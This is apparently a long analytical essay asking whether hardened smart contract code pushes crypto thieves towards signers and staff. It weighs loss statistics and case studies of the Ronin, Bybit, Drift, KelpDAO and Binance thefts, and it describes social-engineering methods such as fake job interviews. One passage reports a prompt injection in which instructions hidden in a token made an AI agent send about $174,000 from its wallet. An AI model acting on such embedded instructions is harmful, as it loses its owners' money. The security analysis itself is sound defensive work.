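The case most like a move from code to signers is cocaine trafficking through the port of Rotterdam. After the port introduced a range of physical and organisational security measures, port employees became involved in the trafficking by bypassing security checks or supplying information and access cards. CREST classifies this as perpetrator displacement because a new type of offender appeared. For the traffickers, it was also a change of method, since they now needed someone with legitimate access.

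The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) studied customs officers and similarly argues that the stronger fight against drug trafficking has made corruption "even more essential" to organised crime. Traffickers have to get a container past screening when it enters the port and then get the drugs out. Customs officers can help because they know the procedures, have access to the systems and can use their own discretion. The job requires all three, so a port can't simply remove them.

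Rotterdam has since started a programme called Secure Chain against corruption and the theft of the PIN codes used to collect containers. Cocaine seizures at Europe's three main entry ports have fallen, but the Global Initiative, which studies organised crime, attributes the decline to traffickers adapting rather than to success against the trade. None of this evidence compares the number of bribes before and after the new measures. Bribery is hard to detect, and more policing would uncover more of it even if the amount had stayed the same.

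### Logins and help desks

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a code or a tap on the user's phone. An attacker with a stolen password then needs either the user to approve the login or a help desk employee to reset the second proof.

Google published measurements of login checks in 2019. A prompt on the user's phone stopped all automated attacks, 99% of bulk phishing and 90% of targeted attacks. Codes sent by text message stopped 100%, 96% and 76%. Both checks were less effective against attackers who had picked a particular victim than against those who sent the same trick to everyone.

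In 2022, the ride-hailing company Uber described how an attacker got past the prompt. The attacker had a contractor's password and kept trying to log in, which sent repeated approval requests to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. A common fix is to make the user type in a number from the login screen, so that someone who can't see that screen can't approve the login.

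In 2025, intruders got into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer by impersonation. Its chairman told Parliament that a third party was involved, and the company expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million. When a help desk resets logins for callers who know the right personal details, an attacker with those details needs neither the password nor the second factor.

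Security companies' counts of attempted attacks don't show a general move from passwords to deception, though the companies often present attacks like these as what criminals do now that passwords alone no longer work. Microsoft's security report for 2025 classed more than 97% of identity attacks as password attacks, mostly guessing on a huge scale. Guessing takes so little effort, however, that it would dominate any count of attempts even if deception did most of the damage. It is also unclear whether the people deceiving help desks used to steal passwords. Scattered Spider, the loose criminal group best known for it, grew out of SIM swapping, in which fraudsters persuade a phone company's staff to transfer a victim's number. Its members already had practice in deceiving support staff, and multi-factor authentication may have given them more opportunities without changing their methods much.

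### Casual thieves and determined attackers

Hardening a target can displace crime, but where researchers can compare the crimes that moved with the crimes that stopped, displacement is usually partial. It was greatest where offenders had the skill to switch and a readily available substitute. Three features of the research could lead us to underestimate displacement among state-backed attackers.

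Most of the studies count incidents, and casual offenders commit most of them, so the studies can understate how much of the stolen value moves to other targets. Suppose 90 joyriders each steal a €5,000 car and ten professionals each steal a €50,000 car. If a new device makes all the joyriders give up and all the professionals switch to stealing keys, 10% of the thefts have moved, but they make up 53% of the value. The difference between the two measures could be far larger in crypto theft, where a single case can exceed a billion dollars.

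Distance also protects targets in the physical world. Burglars prefer areas they know, and in research Bennett and Wright published in 1984, only 43% of the burglars they asked said they would look for another target after being thwarted. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. A hacker can reach a treasury on the other side of the world as easily as one nearby, and a hacker who works for a government probably has to keep trying. Government hackers also have less reason to fear arrest, and that fear is part of what makes ordinary criminals stop.

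Evaluations of crime prevention usually follow offenders for a short period, so they can miss slow adaptation. Car thieves took about ten years to find out how to disable immobilisers. A state can pay a team while the team learns a new method, which it can then use for years. An evaluation that ended before the team's first success would wrongly show complete deterrence.

All three point towards more displacement among state-backed attackers, unless they had the people to work on the signers all along.

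## What crypto theft statistics show

Several companies that trace stolen cryptocurrency publish total losses by how the thieves got in. These totals can't show what any one attacker would otherwise have done. But if hardening code moves attackers to people, losses through code should fall, and losses through signers and staff should rise by part of that amount.

In *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*, TRM Labs, which sells software for tracing funds, counted 207 thefts worth $972 million, compared with 83 thefts worth $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025. Code exploits made up 125 of the 207 thefts. Infrastructure compromises made up about 15% of the thefts but 76% of the money stolen. The median theft was $219,000, but a few very large thefts raised the mean to $4.7 million.

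Attackers were exploiting code more often than ever, but most of the money was stolen through keys and signing systems. Arguments for displacement usually rely on the amounts stolen.

### How much depends on a few thefts

Two thefts in April 2026, from the exchange Drift and the KelpDAO bridge, totaled $577 million, and TRM classes both as infrastructure compromises. Without them, infrastructure compromises account for $162 million of the $395 million stolen, or 41%.

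Other counts are just as sensitive to the largest thefts. Unchained reports that the security firm Blockaid found 212 thefts in the same six months and attributed 74% of the losses to "operational" attacks, a similar category. Hacken's *Q1 2026 Security & Compliance Report* and *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* together give 84% if phishing is included. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, sorted 218 thefts documented by the website rekt.news and found a share of 71% for 2025. The last column below recalculates each share without the largest thefts of this kind.

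| Source and period | Share of value through people, keys or signing systems | Thefts left out | Share without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs, 2025 | 76% | Bybit | 52% |
| TRM Labs, first half of 2026 | 76% | Drift, KelpDAO | 41% |
| Blockaid, first half of 2026 | 74% | Drift, KelpDAO | 43% |
| Hacken, first half of 2026 | 84% | Drift, KelpDAO, one individual's wallet | 50% |
| Beyer, 2025 | 71% | Bybit | 25% |

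Leaving out only the largest thefts of one kind is a bit unfair. The biggest code exploit of 2025 took $223 million from the exchange Cetus. If that theft is left out too, Beyer's share is 33% and TRM's is about 62%. This correction hardly matters for the first half of 2026, because the largest code exploit Hacken recorded took only $26.4 million.

The largest thefts matter to anyone deciding what to protect. But if attackers in general were moving from code to people, the shift should also be visible among ordinary thefts, where the money is split much more evenly between infrastructure attacks and code exploits. Even without Drift and KelpDAO, infrastructure thefts took more on average. By TRM's figures, the remaining 29 or so averaged about $5.6 million, while the 125 code exploits averaged at most about $1.7 million.

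Any annual breakdown of 2026 crypto thefts by method mostly reflects one theft, from Binance on 29 October. Thieves moved roughly $6.36 billion out of the exchange in about 20 minutes, according to *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026). Hacken's total for the previous nine months, covering all methods, was $2.43 billion. Adding Binance to TRM's figures for the first half of the year raises the infrastructure share from 76% to 97%. Even if all of TRM's first-half total of $972 million had been stolen through code, the infrastructure share would still be 87%.

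The Binance figure isn't settled either. The company froze about $3 billion of the stolen assets within a day, and recovering them would halve the loss. It initially found that the breach "may involve" an engineer's compromised laptop, and it found no evidence that a private key had leaked. TRM would class a laptop compromise as infrastructure, but the investigation hasn't yet established whether this was an operator-side attack.

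### Why the firms' totals differ

Beyer's total for 2025 is $2.36 billion, while TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) gives $2.87 billion. Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*, reports more than $3.4 billion from Chainalysis, another tracing company, and Hacken's *2025 Yearly Security Report* gives over $4 billion. TRM, Chainalysis and Hacken attribute similar amounts to North Korea, between $1.9 billion and $2.04 billion, so most of the difference between their totals is in what they attribute to everyone else.

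Firms' totals differ partly because some count scams. In January 2026, someone posing as technical support persuaded a person to give up the recovery words for a hardware wallet and took $282 million. Hacken includes this theft, while TRM leaves scams out of its hack totals. Hacken's total for the first half of 2026 is about $275 million higher than TRM's, so this theft alone could explain the gap.

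Firms also value the same theft differently. Beyer records a $586 million loss from Binance's BNB bridge in 2022, when an attacker created tokens out of nothing. Matthews (2026), in *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*, reports that the attacker got away with only about $115 million. At the stablecoin issuer Resolv in March 2026, a thief created about 80 million tokens, each meant to be worth a dollar, but exchanged them for about $25 million.

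Counts of thefts vary even more between sources than estimates of their value. For the first quarter of 2026, Beyer counts 15 (up to 27 March), the public database DefiLlama 34, Hacken 44 and TRM 84. Most of the difference comes from small thefts, and each firm decides which of these to record.

This affects how we read the jump in 2026. TRM's 207 and Blockaid's 212 look like good confirmation of each other. But The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* reports that Blockaid verified 3.4 times as many thefts in those six months as in all of 2025, which implies only about 62 for that year, where TRM found nearly 150. The firms agree about 2026 and disagree by more than a factor of two about the year they compare it with. Some of the increase may come from better detection of small thefts, although Hacken's count also rose, from 32 to 44 between the first quarters of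 2025 and 2026. (A third apparent confirmation is weaker. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) gives figures from the bug-bounty company Immunefi that match TRM's exactly, at 207 thefts and $972 million, so Immunefi may not have counted separately.)

Nearly all of these firms sell some kind of protection, so alarming totals help their sales. TRM's half-year report ends by recommending its own products. Beyer works for a company that audits contracts, but his main finding, that audits miss the causes of about half the losses, does not promote audits.

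### Year by year

Beyer's figures are the most useful for comparing years because he classified the whole period under one scheme. His "human-vector" category covers stolen keys, phishing, compromised suppliers and attacks on governance votes. Like infrastructure compromise, it is broader than operator-side attacks.

| Period | All thefts | Total value | Human-vector thefts | Human-vector value | Share of value | Value of other thefts |
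|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46 | $2.91bn | 11 | $502m | 17% | $2.41bn |
| 2023 | 53 | $1.28bn | 19 | $843m | 66% | $0.44bn |
| 2024 | 45 | $1.08bn | 17 | $803m | 75% | $0.28bn |
| 2025 | 59 | $2.36bn | 19 | $1,667m | 71% | $0.69bn |
| 2026, to 27 March | 15 | $0.13bn | 3 | $34m | 25% | $0.10bn |

The change from 2022 to 2023 looks like textbook partial displacement. Other thefts fell by almost $2 billion while human-vector thefts rose by $341 million, so attackers seem to have made up about a sixth of the drop by targeting people and keys.

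The pattern depends on how Beyer classified one theft. In March 2022, thieves took $624 million from the Ronin bridge after obtaining five of its nine signing keys. Beyer describes it as a compromise of keys and "not a contract-layer event", yet his human-vector total for the year is only $502 million, so he must have counted Ronin elsewhere, most likely under access control. If Ronin is counted as a human-vector theft, the 2022 total for that category rises to $1.13 billion, or 39% of the year's losses, and then falls by a quarter in 2023. Losses through code and losses through people would then both have fallen in 2023, which is not the pattern expected if attackers had moved from one to the other.

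The later years give the case little support. Bybit accounts for 86% of the human-vector losses in 2025, and without it those losses would be the lowest of any full year in the table. There were between 17 and 19 human-vector thefts each year from 2023 to 2025. Auditing grew quickly in the meantime, with published findings rising from 2,526 in 2022 to 7,412 in 2024, partly because more firms had begun to publish. If audits were steadily pushing attackers towards people, we would expect the number of attacks on people to keep growing.

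TRM's categories also don't show losses shifting from code exploits to infrastructure attacks. TRM Labs' *Hack Hauls Halve From 2022* puts total losses at nearly $4 billion in 2022, without a breakdown, and $1.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2023. Infrastructure attacks accounted for 57.6% of the losses in those eleven months, according to ForkLog's *Crypto-industry losses from hacks halve over the year*, while code exploits and protocol attacks together accounted for 21.3%. By 2025, infrastructure's share had risen to 76%, but the share for code and protocol attacks was almost unchanged at 21.7%. The share that fell was everything else, which in TRM's current scheme means other and unknown causes. Investigators may simply have become better at working out what had happened.

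Beyer also found that 105 of the 218 thefts hit projects with at least one public audit. In most of the twelve largest of these, the cause lay outside what a code audit normally covers. This pattern would appear if audits displaced attackers from code to keys, but also if audits removed bugs while key thieves carried on as before. Beyer doesn't report whether key thefts grew faster at audited projects than at unaudited ones, which would help distinguish these explanations.

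### The claim that code exploits fell by 89%

In April 2026 several articles reported that losses from smart contract exploits had fallen by 89% in a year. BlockEden.xyz's *Smart Contracts Got Safer, Crypto Got Worse* (2026), published by a company that runs blockchain servers, credits the figure to the audit firm Sherlock and concludes, "The attackers just moved upstairs." Coinpedia's *If Smart Contracts Are Getting Safer, Why Is Crypto Still Losing $450M* (2026) gave the same figure twelve days earlier but credited it to DefiLlama.

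The figure goes back at least to 3 April, when it measured something else. Noda (2026), in *DeFi's Q1 2026 Hack Report*, also on BlockEden.xyz's blog, used DefiLlama's data to compare losses from every method of theft in decentralised finance (DeFi), which provides financial services through smart contracts. Losses were $169 million in the first quarter of 2026, 89% below the $1.58 billion of a year earlier. The post stresses that the quarter's biggest thieves hadn't touched contract code.

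A DeFi total of $1.58 billion for the first quarter of 2025 almost certainly includes the Bybit theft, even though Bybit is a centralised exchange. Hacken puts DeFi losses for that quarter at only $81 million. Without Bybit's $1.46 billion, the total is about $120 million, and the 89% fall from it becomes a rise of roughly 40%. The reported fall mainly reflects the absence of another very large theft through deceived signers, so it is not evidence that code became safer.

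Hacken's separate figure for contract exploits, however, rose that quarter to $86.2 million, from $27.5 million a year earlier, while losses from access control failures fell by 96%. In the second quarter, contract losses fell from $263 million to $88 million. Across both quarters, they were 40% lower than in the same period of 2025. But the 2025 total includes the Cetus exploit, and if that cost the $223 million listed in Beyer's data, other contract losses more than doubled.

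The longer decline since 2022 is better supported. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* reports Immunefi's finding that DeFi losses had fallen 74% from their 2022 peak of $2.62 billion, and that the median loss had fallen by about as much. In Beyer's table, losses outside the human-vector category were much lower in 2025 than in 2022, even after moving Ronin into that category and valuing the BNB bridge theft at $115 million. Hardening may well have contributed, but several enormous bridge thefts in 2022 make the decline look larger when measured from that year.

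### Why code exploits became more frequent

TRM counted 52 code exploits in all of 2025 and 125 in the first half of 2026. It attributes the increase to the number of protocols, tokens and contracts that attackers can now target. Old contracts add to that number, because a project that moves to a new version usually leaves the old one running, sometimes with customers' money still in it. The $26.4 million exploit at Truebit used an arithmetic mistake in a contract about five years old, a kind of mistake that newer versions of the programming language prevent by default. Hacken describes similar thefts from retired contracts at Aztec, Thetanuts and Raydium, where current audits and monitoring covered only the newer code.

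The increase in the number of targets doesn't explain why attackers find such small ones worthwhile. In the treasury example, attacking unaudited code paid only when the prize was above $4 million. At the same 5% chance of success, a prize of $219,000 justifies spending at most about $11,000. Either attempts cost far less than in the example, or they succeed much more often.

Attackers can save effort by reusing a known bug. Venus Protocol lost money in early 2026 to a weakness that had been public since 2022 and had already affected another Venus deployment 13 months earlier. AI may also reduce the effort each attempt takes, because a model can search thousands of contracts for documented flaws. Hacken considers this kind of search an established use of AI by attackers, along with writing exploit scripts and phishing messages. Defenders can use AI too, and researchers found a four-year-old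 bug in the cryptocurrency Zcash with the help of a language model.

Hacken found no contract exploit in the second quarter of 2026 that investigators had traced to AI with forensic evidence, and it calls the link between new models and the number of thefts speculation. This is weak evidence against the link, because a ledger transaction looks the same whether a person or a model found the bug. There is more suspicion that AI was used in the large thefts. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports TRM's view that the attackers in April appear to have used AI to choose targets and design exploits.

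If AI made it easier to find flaws in code, it would draw attackers towards code, whereas hardening is supposed to push them towards people. This would happen mainly at small, neglected projects, because well-audited ones would still be hard to exploit. AI could also make deception easier at the same time, which would increase thefts through people even if no attacker had switched from exploiting code.

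AI agents that hold money have also become targets. In May 2026 an attacker hid instructions in a digital token sent to an AI agent's wallet. The agent then issued a transfer of about $174,000, and other software carried it out without checking where the instruction had come from. The attacker returned the money within minutes. The case hardly affects the totals, but Hacken calls it the first theft of its kind from a live agent wallet.

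### How small the thefts through keys can be

In the worked example, deceiving signers was also unprofitable below $25 million. Of the 21 operational thefts in Hacken's second-quarter figures, 18 took less than that, and nine of them averaged under $1 million. Unless thieves regularly misjudge how much they will get, obtaining keys must often cost far less than the $1 million in the example, so a small treasury can't count on its size to deter them.

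But some of these thefts involved no deception. Hacken's operational list includes a $6.7 million loss at TrustedVolumes, where the contract didn't check who could add themselves as a signer, which is arguably a code exploit. Several other entries record only that a private key was compromised, which might have happened through a tricked employee, a careless backup or a dishonest insider.

This uncertainty affects the count of operator-side attacks more than the amount stolen. The Drift, KelpDAO and Humanity Protocol thefts account for about 90% of the value in Hacken's operational category, and all three involved an operator-side attack at some stage. At Humanity Protocol, malware on a device gave thieves the keys.

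### Deception and violence against individual holders

Many people keep their own keys, without a multisig or an employer's security team. Chainalysis counted 158,000 compromises of personal wallets in 2025, roughly three times as many as in 2022. Most of the victims had no contract code to audit, so contract audits can explain the increase only if thieves who used to exploit projects moved to individuals. The count contains no information about the thieves' earlier targets.

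A small part of this crime is violent. In a "wrench attack", the attacker threatens or injures a holder until the holder hands over the key or makes the transfer. In an early 2025 case described by Garcia, kidnappers cut off a finger of the co-founder of a Paris wallet company and demanded a ransom. TRM records one physical coercion theft worth $24 million in the first half of 2026, about 2.5% of the total stolen in that period.

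Even that case may be hard to classify. Hacken lists a theft of the same size in the first quarter but attributes it to address poisoning, in which a thief plants a lookalike address in a victim's transaction history and hopes the victim copies it. The two may be separate thefts, but if they are the same, the firms disagree about whether the victim was threatened or tricked.

Hardening could plausibly cause violence. A hardware wallet keeps the key off the owner's computer, so a remote thief can't just copy it, and the owner becomes the easiest way to get it. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis advises people not to talk online about their crypto profits, because doing so suggests they may have a hardware wallet and makes them a physical target. But these figures don't compare attacks on people who have such wallets with attacks on people who don't. Rising prices and visible wealth would attract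 kidnappers anyway, and victims who fear another attack may not report the first.

### The attackers who take the largest sums

The loss figures are compatible with the route-choice model's prediction that displacement occurs mainly among capable attackers with rich targets. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* attributes 22% of stolen value to North Korea in 2022, 37% in 2023, 39% in 2024 and 64% in 2025. A few operations produced most of the value attributed to North Korea. In the first four months of 2026, the Drift and KelpDAO thefts accounted for 3% of incidents and 76% of losses.

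North Korea's share rose from 2022 to 2023, but the amount it stole fell. Applying those percentages to TRM's totals gives roughly $0.9 billion in 2022 and $0.6 billion in 2023. The amount later rose to $1.92 billion in 2025, but three-quarters of that came from Bybit.

North Korean groups also show little sign of ever having depended on code exploits. TRM says their traditional emphasis was simple theft of private keys, and that their attacks have since become more sophisticated. Hacken reports that every theft attributed to North Korea in recent years relied on social engineering and advanced phishing. If that is right, the groups that took the most money had been targeting people all along, and better code did not cause them to start.

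Hardening the code may still have kept attackers focused on people. A team that reads a project's smart contracts, finds no bug and then approaches its developers leaves the same trail on the blockchain as a team that never read the code. Loss totals record only the method that worked, not the methods an attacker tried first or considered too expensive.

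## Thefts that went through signers and staff

Reports on individual thefts reveal more than loss totals because investigators often trace the attackers' steps through the weeks or months before any money moved. Five large thefts are documented well enough to compare: the Ronin bridge in 2022, Bybit in 2025, and Drift, KelpDAO and Binance in 2026. Together they cost about $9 billion. In each theft the attackers deceived at least one person, but only some of those people could approve a payment.

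Investigators attribute all five thefts to North Korea. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI blamed the most recent one on hackers it calls TraderTraitor. North Korea denies it. Kim Yo Jong, a senior party official and sister of the country's leader, accused the United States of "blindly linking" her country to cyber crime, according to Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026). North Korea has denied earlier thefts too, although Prokerala's *North Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026) calls a statement from Kim about hacking rare. The US State Department responded by repeating its concern that such thefts fund weapons programmes.

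This dispute affects the question of displacement. If the attributions are wrong, we can't treat the five cases as the record of one country's hackers over four years, or use them to ask whether those hackers changed their methods.

### Ronin, March 2022

Ronin is a blockchain for the online game Axie Infinity, and its bridge let players move assets to and from Ethereum. Nine machines called validators could sign withdrawals, and each withdrawal needed five signatures. This was meant to force an attacker to carry out several separate break-ins.

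Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. The Block reported in July 2022 that recruiters for a fake company had interviewed a senior Sky Mavis engineer several times and then made a generous offer in a document containing spyware. The attackers used the engineer's computer to get into the company's network and take over its four validators, which left them one short of the five signatures they needed.

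They got the fifth through a forgotten permission. Axie DAO, an organisation set up to support the game, ran a validator. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users, Axie DAO allowed the company to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended the following month, but nobody withdrew the permission, and it still worked in March.

A five-signature threshold protects against theft only to the extent that the signers are independent, and the contract can't detect whether they are because it only counts signatures. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising any one operator. If nine independent operators each run a validator, the chance of getting five or more signatures is about 0.09%. If one company can produce five signatures, the chance is 10%, more than a hundred times higher.

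The thieves took $624 million on 23 March. Sky Mavis found out six days later, when a user complained that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The company later admitted that it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals from the bridge.

### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit kept much of its ether in a multisig whose signers used hardware wallets. On 21 February 2025 the signers, ending with chief executive Ben Zhou, approved what looked like a routine transfer to a wallet the exchange used for daily business.

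The signers checked the transfer on a page from Safe, which provided the wallet software. According to an investigation Safe commissioned, the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer on 4 February. They used that developer's access to alter the page two days before the theft. The change affected only Bybit's wallet, so Safe's other customers had no reason to notice anything. The altered page showed the signers the transfer they expected but sent their devices a different transaction to sign. That transaction replaced the program governing the wallet with one the attackers controlled, and they used it to empty the wallet.

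The signers at Bybit did look at a description of the transaction before approving it, although blind signing is often described as carelessness. The readable description on the web page was false, and the true one on the hardware device was close to unreadable. To catch the substitution, a signer would have had to decode the data, or work out the transaction's expected fingerprint on a separate computer and compare it with what the device showed. Few people would do that for a transfer they had made many times before.

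Adding signers would have helped less than one might expect, because the signers all relied on the same altered page. A rule that flagged large payments might not have helped either, because the transaction they signed moved no ether but let the attackers move it later.

Zhou has said that about half an hour after he signed, a colleague called to tell him the ether was gone. The theft was discovered much faster than the Ronin theft, but this did not reduce the initial loss of about $1.46 billion.

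### Drift, April 2026

At Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, the attackers spent months building trust with the signers. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, mentions fake companies among their methods. Drift used a multisig with five signers so that no one person could hand over control of the platform, but it required only two signatures. The attackers got two signers to approve and took about $285 million.

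The low threshold made their task much easier. If an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving each signer, independently of the others, the chance of deceiving at least two out of five is about 8%. Requiring three signatures would lower it to 0.9%. The real difference is probably smaller, because people who work together tend to trust the same outsiders, and an introduction from a colleague who has already been deceived helps the attacker a lot.

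The approvals also didn't expire. Solana normally discards a signed transaction if nobody submits it within a minute or two, but it also has a type of transaction that stays usable indefinitely. Attackers can collect one approval, wait for the second, and use both when it suits them. By then the signers may have forgotten what they agreed to, and the circumstances that made the request seem reasonable may have changed.

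Drift had no timelock, so the attackers could carry out the theft quickly after their slow preparation. To stop it in time, someone would have had to suspect the business contacts or notice that two open-ended approvals were in circulation.

### KelpDAO, April 2026

The theft of about $292 million from KelpDAO's bridge could easily look like a purely technical failure, because the intended control was LayerZero's automated signing service and no person approved anything.

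The LayerZero developer is the only person known to have been fooled, and was useful to the attackers only as a way into that company's servers. No account of the theft depends on anyone at KelpDAO having been tricked.

The service did compare the forged message with blockchain data, but the attackers controlled the servers that supplied the data. This resembles the Bybit theft, in which an altered page misled human signers. Automating a check avoids mistakes caused by fatigue or embarrassment, but neither a machine nor a person can detect a forgery if the only evidence they consult is false.

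The intruders had about six weeks between deceiving the developer and taking the tokens, and nobody removed them in that time.

### Binance, October 2026: five months of preparation

The Binance theft was more than twice as large as the other four combined. Binance's first notice, *Security Incident Update*, left it unclear whether the attackers had tricked anyone, but its report of 3 November describes a campaign against at least three company engineers that began in June (Binance, 2026). The report's findings have not yet been independently reviewed.

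In June, an engineer on the team that maintains Binance's wallet systems searched the web for a popular AI coding tool. He ended up installing a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program Mac users use to install other software. Binance's security staff noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. By then the attackers had learned what his job was and who worked with him.

In September they approached a second engineer through a legitimate job site, where his profile mentioned Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was looking for a new job at the time. Someone posing as a personnel officer interviewed him by video and showed him a social media account full of personal photos, which made the interview more convincing. A second interviewer claimed to be the chief executive of a company that did not exist. Near the end of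 that interview, the engineer received a coding assignment, which he downloaded onto his work computer.

The assignment contained what Binance calls zero-day malware, meaning malware that security software doesn't yet recognise. The term makes the breach sound a little harder to prevent than it was. New malware always gets past software that looks for known malware, and this malware worked only if an employee ran a stranger's code on a company machine.

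*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) recounts that on 20 October the attackers used this computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the machines of two more engineers. One was the engineer whose computer they had infected in June. His computer now held a token, a kind of digital pass, that allowed its holder to install programs among the exchange's wallet systems. Nine days later the attackers used the token to install their own program there.

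The response in June had therefore worked as intended but didn't protect him. Resetting his credentials made the stolen ones useless, but he needed new ones to do his job, and the attackers now knew whose credentials to look for.

The AI tool is the least familiar part of this attack. Such tools are useful because they connect to many internal systems, but an intruder can use that broad access to move from one employee's machine to another's. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests it thought the tool's access was too broad.

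### What the signing service did

An exchange has to pay withdrawals quickly, so it keeps some of its money in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet and can pay without human involvement. The Ethereum wallet at the centre of the theft had sent 18.9 million transactions, according to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026). Some automation was unavoidable, because a person spending half a minute on each transaction would have needed nearly 80 years of full-time work to review them all.

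Binance used multi-party computation, in which several machines each hold part of a key and sign together, so there was no complete key to steal. The attackers instead sent requests to the signing service from inside the company, outside the normal withdrawal process, and the service signed them. Any limit or review that existed only in the withdrawal process would not have applied to these requests.

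The accounts by Binance, Donnelly and Greig together give this sequence:

| Time (UTC), 29–30 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | First transfers, worth almost $400 million |
| Soon afterwards | An internal alert reports large transfers; the attackers take about $1.4 billion in bitcoin |
| 20:20 | Authorisations signed by Binance's service reach Ethereum |
| 20:24 | One transaction takes about $2.53 billion |
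| 21:29 | Binance announces that customers' funds are safe |
| 23:56 | Last unauthorised transfer |
| 00:10 | Binance cancels the authorisation |

The authorisations at 20:20 used a feature that Ethereum introduced in May 2025. It lets an ordinary account hand some of its powers to a smart contract, mainly so that people can combine several payments into one. The service signed fifty authorisations for a contract that the attackers controlled. Ethereum accepted one of them, which let the attackers move the wallet's assets without asking the service again.

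Like the transaction at Bybit, the authorisation moved no money, so it would not have been stopped by a limit on payment size or a rule requiring a person to approve every payment above, say, $10 million. The service would have needed a rule about which kinds of instruction it could sign. A wallet that exists to pay customers presumably has little reason to give a stranger's contract control over itself, and fifty attempts to do so within moments ought to look odd. Binance says it is now reviewing the scope of its signing policies.

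According to Donnelly, the attackers had also spent about 37 hours preparing on public blockchains, including rehearsals on three of their own wallets, the last about four hours before the theft. But the rehearsals involved a few dollars each and had no visible connection with Binance, so it isn't surprising that nobody raised an alarm.

A clearer warning had come in September, when another exchange, Bitget, lost $387 million in what Donnelly describes as the same way. In Böhme and Moore's model, defenders learn from each attack which link is weakest. Every exchange had about five weeks to learn from Bitget's loss, but at least one very large exchange didn't apply the lesson in time.

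### Detecting the theft and stopping it

Binance's alarm went off within minutes. If the company's order of events and Donnelly's times are both right, it came at least three minutes before the transaction that took $2.53 billion. Three minutes is very little time for a person to understand an alert and work out what to do, but it could be enough to carry out a response prepared in advance.

The company suspended withdrawals, but this didn't stop the theft because the authorisation was recorded on Ethereum and no longer depended on Binance's withdrawal system. Shutting down the hot wallet service didn't cancel the authorisation either. The wallet had to sign a new one to replace it. The wallet's key was split among several machines, so nobody could simply retrieve it and sign, and staff had to devise a special procedure while the theft was going on.

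As a result, the authorisation stayed in force for nearly four hours, while the attackers took about $823 million more from a second account that the first wallet controlled. Donnelly adds that Binance's own operations kept sending money into the compromised wallet. Splitting the key had protected it from theft but slowed the rescue, so people who choose this protection also need to practise cancelling permissions with it in place.

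By the time of its report, the company and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion stolen, and Binance promised to cover customers' losses itself.

### The 57 attempts that failed

Binance also reports that it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts during 2026, including fake interviews, malware disguised as developer tools, compromised browser extensions and fake video-conferencing software. Companies seldom publish such figures, and this one allows a rough estimate of how attractive it is to attack through people.

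If the October theft was the one success in 58 attempts, Binance's defences worked 98% of the time. The thieves kept about $3.5 billion after some assets were frozen, or $60 million for each of the 58 attempts. In the treasury example, deceiving the signers cost $1 million and succeeded 4% of the time. An attacker facing Binance could succeed less often, spend many times as much on each attempt, and still make a large profit.

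Binance's count can include only the attempts that it noticed and thought were North Korean, and several may have belonged to one campaign. It isn't clear whether the June infection is among the 57. If it is, a case counted as "prevented" gave the attackers the information they needed in October. An attempt that steals nothing can still make the next one more likely to succeed, so treating the attempts as independent probably makes the defence look better than it was.

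### Fake recruitment as a method

The thefts from Ronin and Binance, four years apart, both relied on a job offer from a company that didn't exist. By 2026 the approach was well known. Greig describes dozens of North Korean attacks over five years that resembled the one on Binance, and Google and other companies had published warnings.

Fake job offers keep working partly because they ask developers to do something normal. Software employers often set coding assignments, and developers run unfamiliar code as part of their work. A request from an unknown supplier to open the same files would look much stranger. The approach also isolates the target, since someone looking for another job has good reason not to tell colleagues, who might have spotted the problem. Public profiles that name an employer make it easy to find people with useful access.

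Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that employers should expect staff to attend interviews on company time and should restrict what work laptops can download and run. Reguly conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to restrict without getting in the way of the work. Engineers who can install whatever they need often also have access to production systems.

Attackers can also reuse their preparation. StepSecurity's *The Take-Home Test That Runs on Your Work Laptop* describes another invented employer, AccuraSoftHire, which the security company JFrog exposed. Some of the software packages in its interview task remained available for up to seven months. A fake company that lasts for months can interview many people, which would reduce the cost of each attempt well below the $1 million in the treasury example. StepSecurity sells protection for developers'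 machines, so it has an interest in the subject.

### Did the attackers try the code first?

None of the five accounts contains evidence of displacement, such as attackers who looked for a bug, failed, and then turned to the staff.

The Ronin theft is evidence against the idea that hardening automated safeguards moves attackers to people. Seven weeks before it, someone exploited a bug in another bridge, Wormhole, and took more than $300 million. Attackers continued to make large sums from exploiting bridge code for the rest of 2022. The Ronin attackers approached an engineer when bridge code was about as profitable a target as it has ever been, so it is hard to argue that hardening had left them with no other option.

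At Binance, there was hardly any smart contract code to harden. The emptied wallets on Ethereum included ordinary accounts, which, unlike a multisig, have no contract for an attacker to exploit. Audits of smart contracts could therefore have pushed the attackers to Binance only if the same people had previously been stealing from other projects' contracts and moved to exchanges when that became harder.

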